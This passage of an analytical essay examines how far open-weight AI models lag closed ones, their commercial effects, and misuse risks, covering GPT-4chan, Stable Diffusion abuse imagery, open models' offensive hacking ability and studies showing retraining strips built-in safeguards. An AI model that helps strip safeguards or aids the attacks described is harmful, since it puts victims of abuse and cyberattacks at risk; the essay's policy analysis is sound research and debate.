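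The longer lags at the bottom suggest that general scores overstate open models' abilities, but they don't prove that open models are falling further behind, because the later tests cover narrower skills. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models*, supports this. It puts the lag at 4–6 months on nine public benchmarks and 8–10 months on eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Closed labs can train for public tests too, so the difference suggests either that open labs do this more or that open models handle unfamiliar problems less well.

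A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. The four-month lag in May 2026 was equal to 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If progress speeds up, a four-month lag will mean a larger difference.

Distillation may be one reason why the lag stays short without disappearing. Anthropic counted 3.4 million exchanges with Claude in a campaign that it traced to Moonshot. Romero thought this was enough to matter but could not explain Moonshot's K3 model, since K3 beat the best American models on several benchmarks and "you can hardly distill a teacher model into a superior student". But a student can outscore its teacher on some benchmarks, because benchmarks test particular skills, and a lab can copy some skills from a stronger model and add others through its own training. Romero's conclusion that Moonshot could be both distilling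 and very good at building models is more convincing.

### What do customers pay to avoid it?

Sernau predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were comparable, but they have paid large sums. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that professional forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and that the companies had passed $100 billion by July. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the companies' combined revenue grew more than fourfold in 2025, then another 3.5 times, from $30 billion to $105 billion, by August 2026. It is therefore at least 14 times what it was just before DeepSeek released R1.

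Sernau could correctly reply that the free models were never quite comparable, but that would mean conceding that a lead of a few months is worth a great deal. Habit and convenience, which Hazy Research had pointed to in 2023, must account for some of the revenue, but they don't easily explain why it grew faster in 2026. You and Bye suggest that around the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in late 2025, coding agents became good enough to bring in a lot of new business.

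A customer might not switch from GPT-5.6 Sol to K3 because the savings are small. Romero quotes figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that put the average cost of a task at $0.94 for K3, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. If a failed task wastes $10 of an employee's time, GPT-5.6 Sol makes up the ten-cent difference by succeeding on one more task in every hundred. Opus 4.8 is harder to justify, since K3 is cheaper and beats it on most of Moonshot's benchmarks.

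People who download an open model for free also need computers that can run it. At four bits per weight, K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes, 350 times as much as the shrunken LLaMA that hobbyists ran in 2023. Scientific American reported that Moonshot itself stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity.

Many customers have still switched. In mid-July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among many models, all came from Chinese companies, according to Fortune (2026). Airbnb has used Qwen for customer service, and the coding start-up Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before K3. But OpenRouter's ranking, like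 the figure of 50 million images a day for DALL·E mini, measures use, and cheap models attract a lot of use that brings in little money. The ranking also leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

A short lag could still keep the closed labs from turning their revenue into profit. In *Weekly Top Picks #112*, Romero (2026) cited Epoch AI's accounts for GPT-5, which show that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch and that the model made about $3 billion in gross profit during its four months at the frontier. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed almost seven months to earn back its R&D spending. Romero adopted Epoch AI's description of such models as "rapidly-depreciating infrastructure", whose value a company must extract before something better arrives. He went further in July, in *7 Consequences of America Finally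 Losing Its AI Edge to China*, where the first consequence of K3 he listed was that frontier capability becomes harder to turn into money.

OpenAI shows some sign of strain. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed an October TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Open models may account for part of the shortfall, but Anthropic is at least as likely a cause. It overtook OpenAI during the year, with about $65 billion in annualised revenue against OpenAI's roughly $40 billion. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5, the rival models that surpassed GPT-5, were also closed.

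## How far should misuse risk limit openness?

In a June 2022 essay, Romero wrote that OpenAI couldn't compete with open source, but the essay was mainly a warning about open models. He told readers of The Algorithmic Bridge that he had considered not publishing it because it might draw attention to the model he was warning about.

That model was GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, made it by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, on 3.5 years of posts from /pol/, a 4chan board where many users post racist and other hateful messages. He then used bots running the model to post more than 30,000 messages on the same board within days. Kilcher called this a prank. He also put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download, although he said in his video that the model wasn't ready for use anywhere.

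Romero saw some scientific value in training GPT-4chan and comparing it with models designed to be less toxic. He objected to publishing the weights because Kilcher then lost control over how others used them. Hugging Face first disabled the model's demo on its site, then blocked downloads. It looked for a licence or access restriction that would limit the model to research, found none it trusted, and kept the block.

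By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere, according to The Gradient (2022), an online magazine about AI. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but the site's gating feature wasn't ready. The Gradient pointed out that he could still have kept the weights private and asked researchers to email him for them, as he did with the bots' logs.

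### Safety above openness

Romero saw three options. Companies could keep their models closed, which he rejected because it let firms like OpenAI decide who could use them. Developers could publish everything, which he thought might be better than secrecy but could be dangerous. He preferred something in between and summed up his priorities as "Safety > Openness > Privacy and control". By privacy he meant companies keeping their models to themselves.

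Romero took two proposals for this middle course from Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher who compared AI with medicine. People who wanted a risky model would register, describe their research and sign an agreement on how they would use it. "Model custodians" such as Hugging Face would be responsible for how people used the models they hosted. He expected good gating to prevent most misuse. Making hosts responsible would give them a reason to check models before publishing them, but Hugging Face hosts far more models than its staff could examine closely.

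Romero accepted that some harm was inevitable, even though a literal reading of his ranking would forbid almost every release, because any capable model can do harm. He reserved bans, temporary or permanent, for risks that were "too big or too uncontrollable". He argued that medical researchers wouldn't publish the chemical data of a deadly virus in the name of open source, and physicists wouldn't publish exact instructions for a hydrogen bomb. GPT-4chan was far less dangerous than either, but he thought its research value was too small to justify the harm it might do.

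Romero added that a ban made sense only if it came from people friendly to open source. Hugging Face's block on GPT-4chan met this condition, but OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019 did not. His worry is reasonable, since a company that profits from secrecy has a motive to exaggerate the danger. But OpenAI acted before anyone could download GPT-2, while Hugging Face acted after more than a thousand people had downloaded GPT-4chan. Only a ban imposed before release can keep weights out of circulation. Having outsiders check a company's claims about danger would address the worry about motives better than ignoring those claims.

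One reader rejected the whole approach in a comment below the essay. He wrote that if he used GPT-4chan to hurt someone, he alone would be responsible. In his view, sharing a model is only telling people how to use some mathematics, and it violates nobody's rights until a particular person is harmed. This is a coherent view of blame, but it would also permit publishing the recipe for the virus, which is information too and hurts nobody until someone uses it. Blaming users also does little to prevent harm when nobody can identify them.

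### A licence as a guardrail

Two months later Romero applied the ranking to Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI had just released. In The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion Is the Most Important AI Art Model Ever*, he praised the company for taking safety "very seriously". His main evidence was the licence, OpenRAIL-M, which allowed commercial use but restricted harmful uses. Anyone who built a new version of the model had to pass on at least the same restrictions. Romero called such guardrails just as important as openness, though he admitted the model might do harm even with the licence.

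A licence can deter a company that has customers and a reputation to lose. It does much less to stop someone who ignores it in private, as people could when running Stable Diffusion at home on a high-end gaming card. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models had served Chinese military purposes, which their licence explicitly prohibited. Restricting the weights to approved people is stricter, but it fails as soon as one of them passes the weights on, and LLaMA's leaked within a week. Neither method lets a developer take weights back from people who already have them.

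Stable Diffusion later became one of the clearest examples of harm from an open model. In a 2024 Tech Brew interview, *Are open-source AI models worth the risk?*, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford said that sexual images of children and intimate images of adults made without their consent were the two harms with comprehensive evidence. He cited an Internet Watch Foundation figure that child abuse material online had grown about tenfold in 12 to 18 months. He said much of the generated material came from open models such as Stable Diffusion. The volume of material also makes it harder for police to tell which images show real children who need rescuing. Casper (2025) explains in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* that offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline, where others have little opportunity to moderate what they make.

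The licence therefore failed to provide the safety that Romero had ranked first. Stability AI could have done more before the release, for example by removing sexual images from the training data, but a licence could work only if users chose to follow it.

### The "end of the AI alignment era"

By January 2025 Romero expected competition to weaken safeguards at the closed labs too. In his essay on DeepSeek's "victory", he wrote that its success was "the beginning of the end of the AI alignment era". He argued that American labs spend a lot of time and money on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, and on guardrails that limit what their models will do. DeepSeek focused less on both and had still built an excellent model. Romero thought DeepSeek's R1 wrote better than ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude because it was less "lobotomized", although it had safeguards of its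 own.

He reasoned that users would choose the less restricted model because nobody likes to be patronised. The American labs would then have to choose between their principles and their income, and he expected them to choose income.

This argument conflates two kinds of safety work. Users may well dislike a model that refuses their requests, but they also want one that follows instructions and doesn't mislead them, which is part of what alignment research is about. Competition therefore discourages excessive refusals much more than it discourages alignment as a whole.

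It's also hard to show that customers choose open models for their looser rules. Axios attributed the success of Chinese models in July 2026 to low prices and customisability. Customisation includes removing restrictions, but it also includes training a model on a company's own documents. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue even though its Claude was one of the three models Romero called lobotomized. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and Romero wrote that the company was leaving "a ton of money on the table".

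His prediction looks better if it is limited to open models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with offensive hacking in a joint evaluation by British and American government testers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused only occasionally. But competition for users may not be the main cause, because developers of open models have less reason to invest in refusals that users can train away.

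### Did Romero drop the ranking?

In that essay, Romero said that a world-class open-weight model is good for everyone, and he attached no safety condition. We can only infer whether he had given up the 2022 ranking. He was answering people who distrusted R1 because it was Chinese, and he may have thought R1 was too weak to be a serious danger. Still, he was predicting a race in which labs would neglect safety, and in 2022 that would have been a reason to hesitate about release.

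Romero (2026) returned to the question in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, where he compared Mythos to a "nuke for code", except that people could also use it for good, because someone who can find a security flaw can also repair it. He asked whether it would be better if anyone could buy the materials and instructions for a small nuclear weapon, and answered "Maybe not". But he wrote that choosing between freedom and safety is sometimes hard, and that he was not taking a position on Anthropic's decision.

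The comparison closely resembles his hydrogen bomb analogy from 2022, which suggests that he still thought some abilities too dangerous for general release. He seems to have relaxed his condition on who may impose a ban. Anthropic is a closed company holding back its own product, as OpenAI was in 2019, yet Romero treated its reasons with respect. He wrote that OpenAI had held back GPT-2 because it did not know what the model could do, whereas Anthropic knew exactly what Mythos could do. He was now also inclined to believe that OpenAI's worry had been genuine.

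Eight days later he was more hostile. Romero (2026), in *Why You Can’t Trust Anthropic Anymore*, wrote that "the non-democratic era of AI has started" and complained that Anthropic was advertising a model that only selected partners in industry and government could use. In July, he introduced K3 as an open model on a par with Mythos in some areas. He asked how the US government would react and warned that bad regulation could put the rest of the world ahead of America. He treated the danger as a geopolitical problem and did not ask whether Moonshot should publish the weights.

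Romero most likely kept the ranking for extreme cases but stopped treating it as a rule for deciding them. In 2022 he said what developers and hosts should do, while in 2026 he mostly described what they were doing and who would lose out as a result.

K3 was also a weaker test of the ranking than his comparison with Mythos implied. The government testers found it the best open model at offensive hacking, but well behind the leading American models. Anthropic had withheld Mythos because of its hacking ability, so a model could match Mythos on other work without posing the same danger.

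### How much risk do open models add?

When critics attacked GPT-4chan, Kilcher asked them for one concrete harm that people couldn't already do with GPT-2 or GPT-J. The Gradient replied that his model saved a would-be abuser much of the work, and that a few days without a documented victim proved nothing. Bommasani and other Stanford researchers later made Kilcher's question more precise by asking about marginal risk, the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools.

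In 2024, the case for limiting openness depended on the kind of harm. Bommasani told Tech Brew that, beyond sexual images, there was growing evidence on voice-cloning scams, but it was unclear how well existing fraud defences would cope. For biological weapons, studies by OpenAI, the research organisation RAND and AISI had generally found that AI models gave no statistically significant advantage over tools such as a search engine. He had seen nothing that materially changed this, though newer models were arriving. The case also depends on who the attacker is. A criminal without money or expertise may gain a lot from a free model, while a government that can train its own gains little.

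Those findings come from much weaker models than the ones people can download in 2026, and the evidence on hacking has changed most. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models lagged the frontier by less than they had through most of 2025, when the gap was 6 to 10 months. One test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open model GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. At advertised prices, a run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which didn't get as far. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results are better evidence of how the models compare than of their chances against a well-protected company.

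Developers can't yet rely on safeguards inside the weights to make up for this. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences against harmful retraining on four open models, and in all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than it was at release. Casper reports that careful selection of training data makes safeguards about ten times harder to remove, which is still not enough. He also counted roughly 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately trained to have no safeguards. Researchers can't say with confidence which defence is best, because earlier studies used different attacks and measures of success (*TamperBench*, 2026).

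Real attacks have increased too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had judged in an earlier assessment that capable open models would probably make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence. On 24 November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency said attackers were combining widely available hacking software with either cheap open models or access to models bought from illegal resellers. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and ordinary good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

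The NCSC's account doesn't separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, so we can't tell from it how many would have happened without open models. Some attackers would presumably have bought access instead. But a company can close a reseller's account once it finds it, while nobody can switch off a downloaded model. Open models probably add to the risk by making attacks cheaper and harder to stop, but how much they add is unknown.

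### Who has to prove what?

Ben Brooks, who warned of "digital feudalism", thinks governments should permit powerful open models by default. He would restrict one only if reliable evidence showed that it posed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures couldn't reduce. He concedes that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw. But he argues that the developer isn't the only safeguard, since social media platforms can remove content, banks can block payments, security firms can repair software, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. He would accept a requirement for outside testing and a documented decision before release.

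Brooks also wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages", but that is no longer a safe assumption about hacking. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability with Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both closed models. Brooks's argument about cheaper measures has held up better, since the NCSC thinks basic security would stop nearly all the attacks it has seen so far. An open model with the abilities of Mythos would be a harder case, because it could find flaws that no one knew to fix.

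Özcan and colleagues argue that developers should have to show credible evidence that a model's risks are manageable before opening it. They want the degree of access to depend on the level of risk, and they argue that waiting for proof of catastrophe could be a serious mistake. Their strongest point is that a developer can release a wrongly withheld model a few months later but can't take back one it wrongly released.

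OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 shows how a developer can act on this without abandoning openness. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then comparing it with other open and closed models. This tests the version a malicious user might make, which is the right one to test when users can retrain the weights. Brooks says OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was less capable than the best closed models, and he objects to making this a general rule.

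For most models Brooks's default is better, because the added risk is small and the benefits are real. For a model with exceptional hacking ability, a delay of a few months is worthwhile if defenders use the time to repair their software. This is close to what Romero recommended in his 2022 ranking, except that the decision has to come before release and can't rely on a licence. But Özcan and colleagues note that when one developer considers a model too dangerous to open, another can release a comparable one with hardly any evaluation, so defenders have only until the least cautious capable lab releases its model.
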